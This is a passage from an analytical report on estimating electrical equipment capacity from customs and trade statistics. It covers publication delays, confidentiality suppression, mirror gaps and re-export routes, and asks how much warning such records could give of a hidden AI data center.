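If the unit value is dollars per transformer, South Korea shipped 54 percent more transformers than a year earlier. Their total capacity would also have grown by 54 percent if prices and sizes stayed the same. But the average value per transformer, which rose by only 0.8 percent, could also reflect higher prices offset by smaller transformers. In CLASP's table, price grows roughly as the square root of capacity. By that relationship, if prices for any given size had risen by 10 percent, the transformers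 would be about 16 percent smaller, and total capacity would have grown by only 29 percent.

If the unit value is in dollars per tonne, weight grew by 54 percent. Capacity grew by the same percentage if the extra weight came from more transformers of the same size, or by 77 percent if the number of transformers stayed the same and each one was heavier.

The monthly figures are even more ambiguous. The U.S. Department of Energy found that delivery of a large transformer could take more than 20 months, so a general price cut of 16 percent between August and September is unlikely. A change in product mix is a better explanation, but its direction depends on the unit of measurement:

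- If the figure is per transformer, a lower value suggests smaller transformers. On CLASP's price relationship they were about 29 percent smaller, and total capacity fell by 5 percent even though the number shipped rose by a third.
- If the figure is per tonne, a lower value suggests larger transformers, because the 100 MVA design costs about €13.50 per kilogram of steel and copper and the 25 MVA design almost €19. Capacity would have risen by 48 percent if the number shipped stayed the same.

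The same published figures are therefore consistent with either a small fall in monthly capacity or a very large rise. Hong also warns that the category combines ultra-high-voltage transformers with some medium and large ones, so the mix could change considerably.

A single month is also a poor guide to the trend. September exports were about 42 percent above the monthly average for the latest twelve months, but the total for those twelve months, $2.355 billion, was only 16.4 percent higher than for the previous twelve. Hyosung's data center orders, at $287 million, are worth slightly more than all of South Korea's September exports in this category, so the timing of a few deliveries could easily produce a jump of this size. Hong attributes American demand both to AI data centers and to the replacement of old grid equipment, and the export total does not separate the two.

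### Solar panels in Pakistan

Analysts have already used trade data to find a large amount of unreported electrical equipment. The energy think tank Ember tracks China's solar exports, for which Chinese customs publishes value, weight and number but not megawatts. According to its *China Solar Export Data Methodology*, Ember estimates the megawatts of exported panels by dividing their value by that month's average price per watt. It takes prices from weekly market reports and weights them by the market shares of different panel types. For wafers, the thin slices of silicon inside solar cells, Ember instead divides weight by grams per watt, which it takes from Chinese government figures.

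The method revealed a solar boom that was largely absent from Pakistan's statistics. According to Ember's *Pakistan Solar Estimation*, Pakistan imported about 8 GW of Chinese panels in 2023 and 16.6 GW in 2024, while its monthly generation statistics included only 680 MW of solar capacity. Satellite analysis and reports from people in the country also pointed to large installations, as did the start of a midday dip in grid demand.

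The exact amount is much less certain. BloombergNEF, a research company, estimated imports of about 5 GW in 2023 and 13 GW in the first half of 2024. Ember thinks the differences between estimates probably come from price assumptions, data sources and the treatment of money laundering. Some importers may have overstated the price of panels to move money abroad, which would make estimates based on value too high. bne IntelliNews' *Pakistan's headline-making 22 GW of solar panel imports* (2025) gives a still higher figure for 2024.

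Ember then estimates how many of the imported panels have been installed. It assumes a six-month delay between import and installation, and subtracts 15 percent for panels that remain in storage or leave the country. It bases both assumptions on countries with monthly capacity data.

Later figures suggest that Ember's assumptions may be too generous. pv magazine's *Pakistan's installed PV capacity estimated above 27 GW* (2026) reports that Pakistan had imported 48 GW of Chinese panels by June 2025. Under Ember's assumptions, about 41 GW of these would have been in use by the end of the year, but the think tank Renewables First estimated installed capacity at between 27 and 33 GW. Industry sources told Ember that no more than 10 percent of panels are stored or re-exported, but a lower rate would raise the 41 GW figure and widen the gap.

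Even so, the lower estimate is about four times the 6.8 GW recorded for net-metered systems, the only official data on these small installations. An analyst using import data would have correctly concluded that Pakistan had a great deal of undeclared solar power, but could have misjudged the amount by 10 GW.

Import totals for solar panels or transformers also don't show how large each installation is. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia imported almost identical amounts of Chinese solar panels in 2023 and 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *Saudi Arabia's surprisingly large imports of solar panels from China* (2025). Nearly all of Pakistan's went onto roofs or beside factories and fields, while Saudi Arabia's went mainly into huge desert solar farms.

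Solar panels are an easier case than transformers in that they are fairly uniform products with a published price per watt, whereas the transformer prices per MVA in CLASP's table vary by a factor of two with size alone.

### Diesel generators in Africa

Researchers have made similar estimates for backup generators, which few governments count. The International Finance Corporation's *The Dirty Footprint of the Broken Grid* (2019) estimates that generators serve 20 to 30 million sites in developing countries. Sun-Connect's excerpt from the report, published under the same title, puts their total capacity at 350 to 500 GW across 167 countries. Researchers at Humboldt State University built the model behind these estimates from the best data available for each country. According to the university's *Schatz Center Report Exposes the Dirty Footprint of Backup Generators*, more than three-quarters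 of the generators are gasoline machines of less than 5 kW, so the total is of little use for estimating the capacity of the large diesel sets that data centers buy.

Wood Mackenzie's *Belching in the Background* relies more directly on trade, using import and export data to estimate that 39 African countries had 123,000 MVA of working diesel generators, or roughly 100 GW. Energy for Growth Hub's *Sizing Africa's Shadow Power System* (August 2026) rebuilt and extended that model, and it contains the clearest published example of estimating capacity from customs weight.

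The Hub started with exporters' records of diesel sets sent to African countries between 2000 and 2024. It used weight because it found that field the most complete and the hardest to misreport. Unit counts were highly inconsistent, and values changed with prices. It then divided the weight by a typical ratio for each tariff category, based on manufacturers' specifications:

| Subheading | Size | Weight per kVA |
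|---|---|---|
| 8502.11 | Up to 75 kVA | 22.5 kg |
| 8502.12 | 75 to 375 kVA | 11.0 kg |
| 8502.13 | Above 375 kVA | 5.3 kg |

Larger generators, like larger transformers, weigh less per unit of capacity. The Hub converted kVA to kilowatts with a power factor of 0.8, the usual figure for generators, and assumed that each machine lasts 15 years. At these ratios, the fifty diesel sets at the hypothetical data center would weigh about 660 tonnes and supply 100 MW.

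The result for Africa was about 170 GW in 2024, equal to 63 percent of the capacity connected to the continent's grids. The Hub also tested its assumptions:

- Generator lives of 13 and 17 years gave 151 and 191 GW.
- Average unit sizes 25 percent smaller gave 149 GW.
- Subtracting 10 percent of the weight for enclosures, packaging and fuel tanks gave 152 GW.
- Two estimates from value instead of weight gave 138 and 161 GW.

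The Hub describes the two value estimates as independent methods that "land in the same place." They help check the conversion from weight to capacity, but all the estimates use the same trade records, so they all miss any generator those records omit. The Hub acknowledges that its data omit local assembly and informal imports. Some countries that re-export generators to their neighbors also report those re-exports inconsistently, which makes their own totals too high.

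These weaknesses matter much more in a search for one site than in an estimate for a continent. The Hub's range of 150 to 190 GW is 40 GW wide, four hundred times the backup capacity of the hypothetical data center. Fifty large generators would stand out more in a small country's imports, but the Hub left out several small countries, including Rwanda, Eritrea and Equatorial Guinea, because their data were too poor.

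## Reporting delays, revisions and suppressed figures

An analyst can use a customs record only after a statistical office publishes it, which often takes one to three months. Later corrections can move a shipment from one month to another, and companies or governments can ask the office to withhold a figure. Anyone trying to find a data center before it starts operating has to allow for these delays, corrections and missing figures.

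### Publication calendars

Statistical offices usually state their delays from the end of the month that the figures cover.

| Figures | Days after the end of the month |
|---|---|
| United States, December 2025 | 50 |
| United States, January 2026 | 40 |
| United States, February to October 2026, as scheduled | 33 to 40 |
| EU, trade with non-members | 46 |
| EU, trade between most members | About 75 |
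| Denmark, detailed figures | 70 |

The first row shows the effect of the 2025 government shutdown. The U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026) came out on 19 February without a date for the next release. The same agencies' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, January 2026* (2026) followed on 12 March with a calendar for the months ahead. The EU delays are from Eurostat's *Information on data*, and the Danish one is from Statistics Denmark's *Timeliness and punctuality*.

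The reporting delay is longest for goods that arrive early in a month. The October figures for the United States are due on 8 December, so a transformer that arrives on 1 October will have been in the country for 68 days when it appears in the statistics.

UN Comtrade depends on data from national offices, so it is rarely the fastest source. It lists when it collected each dataset and whether the data are new or revised.

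The month in the table may also differ from the month when the goods arrived. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Information on the Collection and Publication of Trade Statistics* describes two American import series, "general imports" and "imports for consumption," which differ in much the same way as the general and special trade systems. If an owner keeps a transformer in a bonded warehouse for six months, it will appear in "imports for consumption" six months late. According to Eurostat (2023), countries may record trade between EU members in the month when value-added tax falls due, which depends on the invoice.

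### Carry-over and revisions

Some declarations arrive too late to be counted in the month they belong to. The U.S. Census Bureau calls these "carry-over" and includes them in a later month. Carry-over is tiny compared with total trade, and made up less than 0.1 percent of American goods imports in January 2026.

The bureau corrects its overall totals a month later but leaves the detailed product and country figures alone until an annual revision each June. In the release of 19 February, it cut total goods imports for November 2025 by $1.7 billion, enough to buy about 300 transformers at $5.5 million each, the landed price in the imaginary Malaysian case. Corrected product figures did not appear until 9 June, when the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis published *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026), which revised goods trade back to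 2021. It raised goods imports for 2025 by 0.4 percent, from $3,438.4 billion to $3,451.5 billion, partly because of accounting adjustments unrelated to customs declarations.

A late declaration matters much more for a code with few shipments. Suppose a country normally imports four transformers a month in a certain size class, and two more arrive in March for the hypothetical 100 MW site. The March figure should be six. If the declaration for one of those two is late, the table shows five in March and five in April instead of a spike in March.

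Adding up imports over three months counts the two extra transformers together again, but they stand out less in the larger total. If transformers arrive at random and independently of one another (a Poisson distribution), a country that averages four a month will by chance import six or more in about 21 percent of months, and 14 or more in about 32 percent of three-month periods. Longer periods therefore reduce errors from late paperwork, but each is more likely to produce a false alarm.

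Errors in declarations can also distort detailed product figures, though they barely change total trade. Most involve product codes, quantities or shipping weights, according to the U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. When the formula for a single transformer is used to estimate capacity from weight, an extra zero in the weight multiplies the estimate by about 22. An analyst would notice a 2,000 MVA transformer, but would be less likely to notice a weight that was off by a third.

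The bureau has also found that traders do not file all the required documents, particularly for exports, so a supplier country's records are a less reliable substitute for the host country's.

In trade between EU members, some companies report late or not at all. Member states must estimate the missing trade, but only at the level of the two-digit chapter. If a company fails to report a transformer, the estimate for Chapter 85 may therefore include the transformer's value, while the count under 8504.23 stays too low.

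Some figures take years to become final. Statistics Denmark keeps revising a year's figures until about two and a half years after the year ends. Anyone who tests the method on past data should use the figures as first published, because an analyst at the time would not have had the later corrections.

### Who can have a figure hidden

Statistical offices withhold some figures to protect companies' confidential data. In the EU and Britain, they generally withhold detailed trade statistics only when a company asks. The UN recommends this practice, which is known as passive confidentiality. Each EU member sets its own criteria for granting requests. According to Eurostat, the most common are that fewer than three companies contribute to the figure, or that the company asking has a dominant share of the trade, such as 75 percent.

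Large gas turbines can easily meet these criteria because a few manufacturers make most of them. OEC's *841182 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*, a page on a trade data site, puts world trade in turbines above 5,000 kW at $6.23 billion in 2023, of which the United States exported $2.35 billion. When this trade is broken down by month and by pair of trading countries, many of the figures cover only one seller.

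The buyer may also qualify to have figures suppressed. If a data center's owner imports the only two large turbines that enter a small country in a year, the owner is the only importer under that code. The owner therefore has the best grounds for having figures suppressed on the equipment that would stand out most in the statistics.

When an EU country suppresses a figure, it still counts the trade in its national total and, where possible, in the correct two-digit chapter. Suppressed trade in turbines, for example, is counted in Chapter 84, which also includes servers, chillers and most other machinery. If the chapter total would reveal too much, the country can move the trade to Chapter 99, so the published figures no longer show that the goods were machinery.

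HMRC's *Suppressions policy* sets out three levels for Britain:

| HMRC's level | Total value published? | Total quantity published? | Breakdown by partner country published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 | No | No | No |

At level 2, an analyst can estimate the capacity that Britain imported under a code but can't tell which countries supplied it. Level 3 also removes the weight and unit count, so the analyst has to estimate capacity from prices, which are less reliable for transformers.

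Suppression can also spread to neighboring codes. If HMRC hid the figure for only one code in a group, readers could recover it by subtracting the figures for the other codes from the group's total. HMRC therefore usually hides a second code, the "mask," along with the "target." It also applies the suppression to the six-digit and four-digit totals above the target.

HMRC's *Gas turbines of a power > 5.000 kW (excl. turbojets and turbopropellers)* shows that British statistics divide gas turbines above 5,000 kW by size, with one code for those up to 20,000 kW. If a company had that code fully suppressed, the broader codes 8411.82 and 8411 would be suppressed too. The trade would then appear in Chapter 84 only as part of a row labeled "Suppressed for confidentiality," which HMRC's *Suppression changes in interactive tables* describes.

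Two of the British rules could help someone conceal a data center. A company can apply for suppression under a commodity code before it has traded under that code, as long as it expects to. An owner could therefore apply before the first turbine arrives, although HMRC bases its decision on the value and quantity of the applicant's trade. Government departments can also request "strategic" suppression when they believe that publication would harm the national interest. Another government with a similar rule could lawfully remove evidence of its own hidden cluster from its trade statistics.

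HMRC publishes an updated list of suppressed codes whenever it grants a new request. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *International Merchandise Trade* (2022) is more detailed, listing the restrictions on individual product codes since January 1988 and the dates when each began and ended. An analyst can use such a list to tell a suppressed figure from a true zero. A new restriction on large transformers or turbines would be worth investigating, although the reason would usually be commercial.

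Trading partners' figures sometimes reveal what a country withholds. The data vendor AllThatStats' *Confidentiality in foreign trade statistics* gives the example of polycarbonate, a plastic. Germany withholds its export figures because the main producer, Covestro, wants them kept confidential, but other EU countries published their imports from Germany, so anyone could add up those imports.

Using a trading partner's import figures to recover suppressed exports is becoming less useful within the EU. Since the start of 2026, Finland has based its figures for imports from other members on the exports those members report, according to Finnish Customs' *Confidentiality of data*. Finland's import statistics now contain more suppressed codes because they also reflect other countries' export suppressions. If Germany suppressed its exports of large turbines, researchers could no longer recover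 them from Finland's figures.

### American turbine exports in 2009

In March 2009, the U.S. Census Bureau stopped publishing separate export figures for many aircraft products. Its *Aircraft Industry Trade Data Changes* (2009) explains that the Bureau merged them into a new code, 8800.00.0000, starting with the figures for January 2009. A list from the U.S. International Trade Administration shows that the merged products included gas turbines for civil aircraft, above and below 5,000 kW. These turbines now share a code with tires, seats, helicopters and passenger jets.

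After the change, some exports under 8411.82 still appeared in the published figures. The International Trade Administration's *Aerospace Definition 2009-2012* still has a separate line for aircraft turbines above 5,000 kW that are not for civil aircraft. The list of merged codes also doesn't include turbines for power stations or other uses outside aviation, so exports of those remained there too.

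This suppression was fairly harmless for a data center search. It removed some aircraft engines from the American total for 8411.82, which made the rest a slightly better guide to power equipment. If a maker of power station turbines obtained the same suppression, the loss would be much more serious, because its exports would be combined with many other products in a single figure and an analyst could not tell whether a rise came from turbines or something else.

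### Countries that stop publishing

A government can also stop publishing detailed trade statistics. Russia has withheld its own since 2022, the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An analyst looking for a cluster there has to rely on other countries' reported exports to Russia, which can also be delayed or suppressed.

A withdrawal on this scale is also weak evidence of a hidden data center. Russia had an obvious reason to conceal its trade from governments enforcing sanctions, and the missing data cover food and cars as well as transformers. A single suppressed code is more informative because it at least shows which product someone wanted to hide.

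### How much warning a customs record gives

Customs records appear late in a project. The table shows a possible schedule for a site whose transformers take 20 months to build, slightly less than the longest delivery times the U.S. Department of Energy described in 2014. The other times are assumptions.

| Month | Event | Trade statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Owner orders the substation transformers | Nothing |
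| 0 to 20 | Factory builds and tests them | Nothing |
| 20 | Transformers leave the exporting country | Export record, published in month 22 |
| 22 | Transformers reach the host country | Import record, published in month 24 |
| 22 to 28 | Crews install and test the equipment | Records of later deliveries |
| 28 | Owner switches on the chips | |

On this schedule, the import record appears when 24 of the 28 months have passed. The manufacturer knew about the order two years earlier.

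The warning time for any site is:

warning = time from arrival to power-on − time from arrival to the end of the month − publication delay − time for analysis

The next table uses American, EU and intra-EU publication delays for its three cases. The figures for installation and analysis are again assumptions.

| Days | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| From arrival to power-on | 365 | 180 | 90 |
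| From arrival to the end of the month | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Publication delay | 35 | 46 | 75 |
| Analysis | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| **Warning** | **323** | **89** | **−75** |

The warning comes anywhere from almost eleven months before power-on to two and a half months after it. Installation accounts for the largest difference between the cases. Analysts get far more time when the owner buys transformers during construction of the building than when the owner finishes the building first.

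If a country publishes product figures only once a year, a transformer that arrives in January would not appear in them until the following year. By then the site could be running, even with the favorable installation time. Late declarations, a government shutdown or the code changes of January 2028 could delay the figures further. Leased goods and temporary imports may not appear at all.

The exporting country's figures give earlier warning. In the middle case, if the transformers spend 60 days in transit and both countries publish after 46 days, the export record adds 60 days of warning, for a total of 149. But if the exporter knew only of a trader in a third country, the record will show the wrong destination. Private data on individual shipments can also be faster than official statistics.

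These calculations assume that an analyst recognizes the site from its transformers alone. Large diesel generators are a clearer sign, but they may arrive later because the site needs them only shortly before it opens. If they arrive 60 days before power-on and the other assumptions of the middle case hold, the analyst would learn of them 31 days after power-on. The more ambiguous evidence from the transformers would be available about three months before power-on.

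Even a late warning can be useful if the cluster has to run for a long time. Parshall estimates that a very large training run on 20,000 H100s would take two years. A warning 75 days after power-on would then leave about 90 percent of the run. If the run took only three months, the same warning would come about two weeks before it finished.

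## Comparing both sides' records and tracing third-country routes

A shipment between two countries normally appears in the statistics of both. When both countries publish their records, an analyst can check one against the other, and a large difference may mean that goods went somewhere other than the declared destination. But most differences have lawful causes, and many are larger than the cost of a big data center's transformers.

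### The mirror gap

The mirror gap is the difference between the two countries' figures for the same trade. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value, so the analyst has to add these costs to the exporter's figure first:

mirror gap = importer's figure − exporter's figure × (1 + f)

Here f is the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value at the exporter's border. In the hypothetical transformer shipment from South Korea to Malaysia, f was about 0.08.

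Malaysia's record for that month listed seven transformers from South Korea, worth $38 million. Suppose South Korea reported exporting only six to Malaysia, worth $30 million, and recorded the seventh as an export to Singapore. The gap is then 38 − 30 × 1.08, or $5.6 million, which is the value of the seventh transformer, including the trader's markup.

An analyst can also compare the number of machines, which needs no correction for freight. Weight is less reliable for recent American imports of transformers because the new nameplate weights include oil that the exporting country may have left out.

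UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a guide for national statistical offices, starts with the simple difference between the two figures and then removes the parts that have known causes:

remaining gap = (imports − imports through third countries − freight and insurance − goods delayed in transit) − (exports − re-exports of foreign goods)

The guide applies this to trade between Canada and China in 2016. Canada reported $48.6 billion of imports from China, but China reported only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. Chinese goods worth $20.7 billion had reached Canada through other countries, mainly the United States. Correcting for these goods, along with two small corrections for timing and re-exports, reduced the gap from $21.3 billion to $0.5 billion. The guide made no correction for international freight because Canada excludes it from import values. An analyst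 who assumed the usual 8 percent for freight would have created a false gap of about $2 billion.

The same corrections worked less well for individual products. In the table, a positive gap means that the importer's figure was higher.

| Trade in 2016 | Published gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| All goods, China to Canada | $21.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Mobile phones, China to Canada | $1,967 million | $687 million |
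| Video game consoles, China to Canada | −$304 million | −$590 million |
| Light vehicles, Canada to China | −$542 million | −$1 million |
| Durum wheat, Canada to China | $213 million | $204 million |

Canadian re-exports explained almost all of the gap for vehicles, but the correction made the gap for game consoles larger. When a gap remains, the UN Statistics Division recommends going back to the original declarations, and to the companies if necessary, though an outside analyst usually can't do either.

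### Lawful causes

The sign of a gap helps narrow down its cause.

| Cause | Whose figure is higher? |
|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Importer's |
| Purchase through a trader in a third country | Importer's |
| Re-export of foreign goods by the exporting country | Exporter's |
| Goods still in transit at the end of the period | Exporter's |
| Goods in a warehouse or free zone that the importer does not count | Exporter's |
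| Suppression by the importing country | Exporter's |
| Diversion of the goods on the way | Exporter's |

Different product codes can produce a gap in either direction, as with the AI servers that Taiwan and the United States recorded differently.

Only the last row involves goods that failed to reach their stated destination, but four lawful causes produce a gap of the same sign. Timing is the easiest of these to allow for. Muryawan, Nyirongo and colleagues (2021), in *Reflecting Methodological Causes of Bilateral Asymmetry for the Forthcoming Revision of IMTS*, cite an IMF study of ship movements to estimate its effect. Goods shipped from China to South Korea arrive the following month only if they leave in the last few days of a month. For goods going to the American west coast, the period is about the last 12 days. Comparing whole years removes most of the problem but means waiting longer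 for the data.

Purchases through third countries can account for half of a trade flow. In 2014, Mexico reported $10.0 billion of imports from Canada, while Canada reported $5.1 billion of exports to Mexico. According to Mexico's records, American sellers supplied $4.5 billion of the Canadian goods and sellers outside North America supplied another $0.4 billion. Adding those sales to Canada's figure reduces the gap to $0.1 billion.

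For a data center search, free zones are the most important lawful cause of gaps between two countries' trade records. South Africa uses the strict special trade system, which leaves out goods in its processing zones. In 2019, the European Union reported $4.5 billion of gold imports from South Africa, which reported no gold exports to the EU. South Africa imports gold ore into such a zone, refines it there and exports the gold without counting it.

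If a data center's transformers enter a free zone that the host country leaves out of its trade statistics, the exporter's statistics may be their only public record. The mirror gap between the two countries' figures could then be the first sign of the site, although an ordinary factory in the same zone would produce the same gap. Goods can also spend months in customs warehouses, which UN Comtrade lists as a normal cause of differences between countries' figures. According to the UN Statistics Division, China uses the general trade system and includes trade by its bonded and export processing zones, so a site's location in one of those zones should not by itself produce a gap.

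### How large ordinary gaps are

*Trade data defects and their implications for statistical inference*, a conference draft by Linsi, Burgoon and Mügge (2020), compared pairs of countries' figures for their total trade with each other from 1950 to 2014. As a share of the sum of the two figures, the median gap was 23.6 percent and the mean was 34.5 percent. At the median, one country's figure is about 62 percent higher than the other's.

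Importers' and exporters' records can disagree even when both countries have good statistical offices. German and Dutch records of Dutch exports to Germany differed by more than 20 percent on average between 1995 and 2014. The mismatch is worse for small flows. The correlation between importers' and exporters' figures was 0.94 across all pairs but only 0.34 among the smallest 58 percent of flows. Linsi and colleagues tried to explain the gaps statistically, but a substantial part remained unexplained even in their most detailed models.

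Gaps are smaller among major traders. *Separating Time-Varying Network Composition from Predictive Dependence under Noisy Network Measurement* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.20 log points, or about 22 percent, for trade among 18 economies between 1995 and 2020. That figure includes freight and insurance costs.

Suppose a country imports $400 million of large transformers a year from one supplier country, and the two countries' records differ by 20 percent. That gap is $80 million, or about fifteen transformers at the landed price in the Malaysian example. The two transformers for the hypothetical 100 MW site would cost $11 million. Their absence from one country's figures would not stand out unless the gap was normally very stable or the country imported so few large transformers that an analyst could compare them one by one.

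### Re-export hubs

When equipment is shipped through a trading hub, the country named in the exporter's statistics may not be the country where the equipment is used. About 90 percent of Hong Kong's exports are re-exports, according to the OECD article *The re-export puzzle* (2026). These are mainly electrical machinery, telecommunications equipment and computers. Singapore, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, Panama and the United States are also major hubs.

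Hubs can create very large gaps between trading partners' records. In 2024, American and Mexican figures for semiconductor shipments from the United States to Mexico differed by $10.2 billion. Many of the chips were made in other countries, and Mexico recorded them under those countries while the United States counted them as exports to Mexico.

Analysts can reconstruct more of a route if the goods formally enter the hub's customs territory and leave again, because the hub should then record an import and a re-export. Goods that only change ships there are transshipments, which trade statistics exclude. A transformer that changes ships in Singapore may therefore not appear in Singapore's figures, even if the Korean factory named Singapore as the destination.

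Even formal re-exports are often missing from UN trade data. The OECD found that only about 30 percent of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports to the UN, and about 20 percent also report the origin. The host country's record of where goods were dispatched from is a better link between the factory and the site. In 2021, Muryawan and colleagues counted 63 countries that reported both the country of origin and the country of consignment for their imports. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster could leave the country of consignment out of its published data.

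The OECD publishes a corrected dataset, the Balanced International Merchandise Trade Statistics, which covers about 200 economies at the six-digit level. To produce it, the OECD removes freight from import values, attributes re-exports to the countries that produced the goods, and reconciles importers' and exporters' figures. When a hub does not report where its re-exports came from, the OECD infers the most likely source from the usual pattern of trade. It also assigns suppressed trade to its most likely product code.

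These corrections help estimate how many transformers a country normally buys and from whom. They are less suitable for finding an unusual purchase, because filling gaps with the most likely value tends to make a new route look like an old one. An analyst could use the balanced figures as a baseline and look for anomalies in the original data.

### Chinese transformers and Vietnam

The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that represents American producers and campaigns for tariffs, has used trade totals to argue that Chinese transformers may be reaching the United States through Vietnam. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* compares two flows under heading 8504:

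| Trade under heading 8504 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China's exports to Vietnam | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| US imports from Vietnam | $0.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Difference | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |

The group puts the increases at $1.5 billion and $1.4 billion and calls the match "a signature of potential transshipment." Over the same period, China's direct share of American imports under the heading fell from about 27 percent to 10 percent. Tariffs gave Chinese exporters a strong reason to use another route, so the suspicion is reasonable, but other explanations also fit the totals.

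Heading 8504, which the group labels "transformers," also covers static converters (such as computer power supplies), inductors and parts. China could have sent Vietnam more power supplies while Vietnam sent the United States more transformers, and the two increases would still match.

Some of the Chinese goods probably left Vietnam inside other products. American imports of computers and servers from Vietnam rose from $2.1 billion in 2020 to $34.4 billion in 2025, by the Coalition's own figures. Those machines need power supplies, and if Chinese power supplies made up just under 5 percent of the value of that increase, they would account for the entire $1.5 billion rise in China's exports to Vietnam. They would have entered Vietnam under 8504 and left under 8471, so they would not appear in American imports of transformers.

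Vietnamese factories could also have made more of the goods themselves. The Coalition accepts this explanation for part of the trade with Thailand, whose exports to the United States rose by $2.5 billion while its imports from China rose by only $1.1 billion. A country with growing factories may well buy more Chinese parts and sell more finished equipment, and the two increases could happen to be about equal.

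Research on Vietnam's trade as a whole shows how much national totals can overstate rerouting. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, used records of individual shipments and calculated

rerouted share = the smaller of (exports to the US, imports from China) ÷ exports to the US

for each eight-digit product and quarter. With national totals, this attributed 21.1 percent of the growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021 to rerouting. When they required the goods to enter and leave through the same province, the share fell to 8.8 percent. Total growth was $52.8 billion, so the estimates are about $11.1 billion and $4.6 billion. Another 39.8 percent of the growth was value added in Vietnam, and the rest was imported content, including Chinese parts.

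An even stricter test requires the same company to import and export the product. *Exports in Disguise*, an earlier summary by Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues (2025), estimated that rerouted goods made up 16.5 percent of Vietnam's exports to the United States by the national measure and 1.7 percent by the company measure. The company measure misses goods that one firm imports and another exports, so the true figure is probably between the two.

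The formula gives a maximum of 100 percent for both 2020 and 2025 when applied to the Coalition's totals, because China's exports to Vietnam were larger than Vietnam's exports to the United States in both years. The result therefore doesn't show how many of the Vietnamese transformers were really Chinese, which could have been anywhere from none to all.

Evidence on capital goods, which probably include large transformers, fits the Coalition's explanation slightly better. In *Just passing through?*, Zou and Gong (2026) followed 1,360 companies in Vietnam that had exported to the United States before the 2018 tariffs. Companies more exposed to the tariffs on Chinese goods began passing on finished Chinese products in the third quarter of 2018. Local processing of Chinese inputs increased only after the United States raised tariffs again in May 2019. That increase was concentrated in consumer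 goods, with no significant increase for capital goods.

But few companies in the sample exported capital goods, which makes a real increase harder to detect. The data also end in 2019, and a company that decided that year to build a transformer factory could have been exporting from it well before 2025.

The Coalition's result for Mexican switchgear is more convincing. Between 2020 and 2025, China sent Mexico $0.46 billion of goods under heading 8537, while Mexico sent the United States $41.5 billion. Even if all the Chinese panels had gone on to the United States, they would have made up only about 1 percent of Mexico's exports there. If the Chinese figures are roughly right, large-scale relabeling of panels shipped directly from China is impossible.

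The ratio does not show how much of each panel is Mexican. Chinese circuit breakers could enter Mexico under headings 8535 or 8536 and leave inside a panel under 8537. Panels could also arrive from China through a third country. The Coalition also used different tests for the two countries, comparing increases for Vietnam and cumulative totals for Mexico.

Totals like these can rule out rerouting when shipments into the third country are much smaller than shipments from it to the final destination, but they can't confirm it when the two are similar. A better test for Vietnam would compare only subheading 8504.23, which covers liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA, by number and weight as well as value. If China sent Vietnam few of these transformers and Vietnam sent the United States many, relabeling could not explain the trade.

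For someone looking for clusters in Vietnam, the two explanations give different estimates of how much electrical equipment stayed there. If the extra Chinese goods went on to the United States, $0.9 billion of equipment stayed in Vietnam in both 2020 and 2025. If Vietnamese factories made the extra exports from local materials, the Chinese goods stayed, and Vietnam had $1.5 billion more equipment to install in 2025 than in 2020.

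### Goods that disappeared on the way through Russia

Research on trade with Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine uses mirror gaps with much better controls. In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) studied exports from the EU and Britain to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. All three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and European goods can reach them overland through Russia.

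They first asked whether exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries had risen unusually. Their data covered each six-digit product in each month from 2017 to 2023, and they made three comparisons at once: before and after the sanctions, sanctioned and other goods, and the three countries and the rest of the world. For example, if exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia rose by 80 percent and exports of other goods by 50 percent, while the increases elsewhere were 10 and 5 percent, the effect linked to sanctions would be (80 − 50) − (10 − 5), or 25 percentage points. The subtractions remove the effects of a general boom in Armenia and of a worldwide rise in demand for the sanctioned products.

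In the real data, exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by about 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. There was no such difference before the war, and the new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

In the second part of the study, Chupilkin and colleagues measured mirror gaps as the logarithm of reported imports divided by reported exports for each product, pair of countries and year. Changes in this ratio can be used without explaining its normal level, because freight costs and national recording practices largely cancel out if they stay the same.

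Between 2017 and 2021, the three countries' recorded imports from Europe roughly matched Europe's recorded exports to them. In 2022 the ratio of imports to exports fell by more than 40 percentage points, and it fell further in 2023. More than $2 billion of goods a year left Europe for the three countries without appearing in their import statistics. The ratio fell by about 30 percent more for industrial goods under sanctions than for goods not under sanctions.

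The change was especially clear for some products. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had previously reported imports of one group of vehicle parts worth 89 to 110 percent of the exports Europe reported. In 2022 the figure was 30 percent. For a group of engine parts, it fell from 95 percent in 2021 to 17 percent.

Chupilkin and colleagues concluded that about half of the unusual exports had been "lost in transit," presumably because the goods stayed in Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2025) give the same estimate in a later version, *The Eurasian Roundabout*. Trade through the three countries replaced less than 10 percent of the sanctioned goods that Europe had stopped sending directly to Russia, but for more than 450 products it replaced over half.

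Several checks support this explanation. Trade with India, which does not border the customs union, showed no similar losses. Trade with neutral countries that border the union showed much smaller losses, perhaps because goods leaving the union for those countries have to pass a border check. After the EU restricted the transit of goods with military uses through Russia in February 2023, losses of those goods fell relative to losses of other products.

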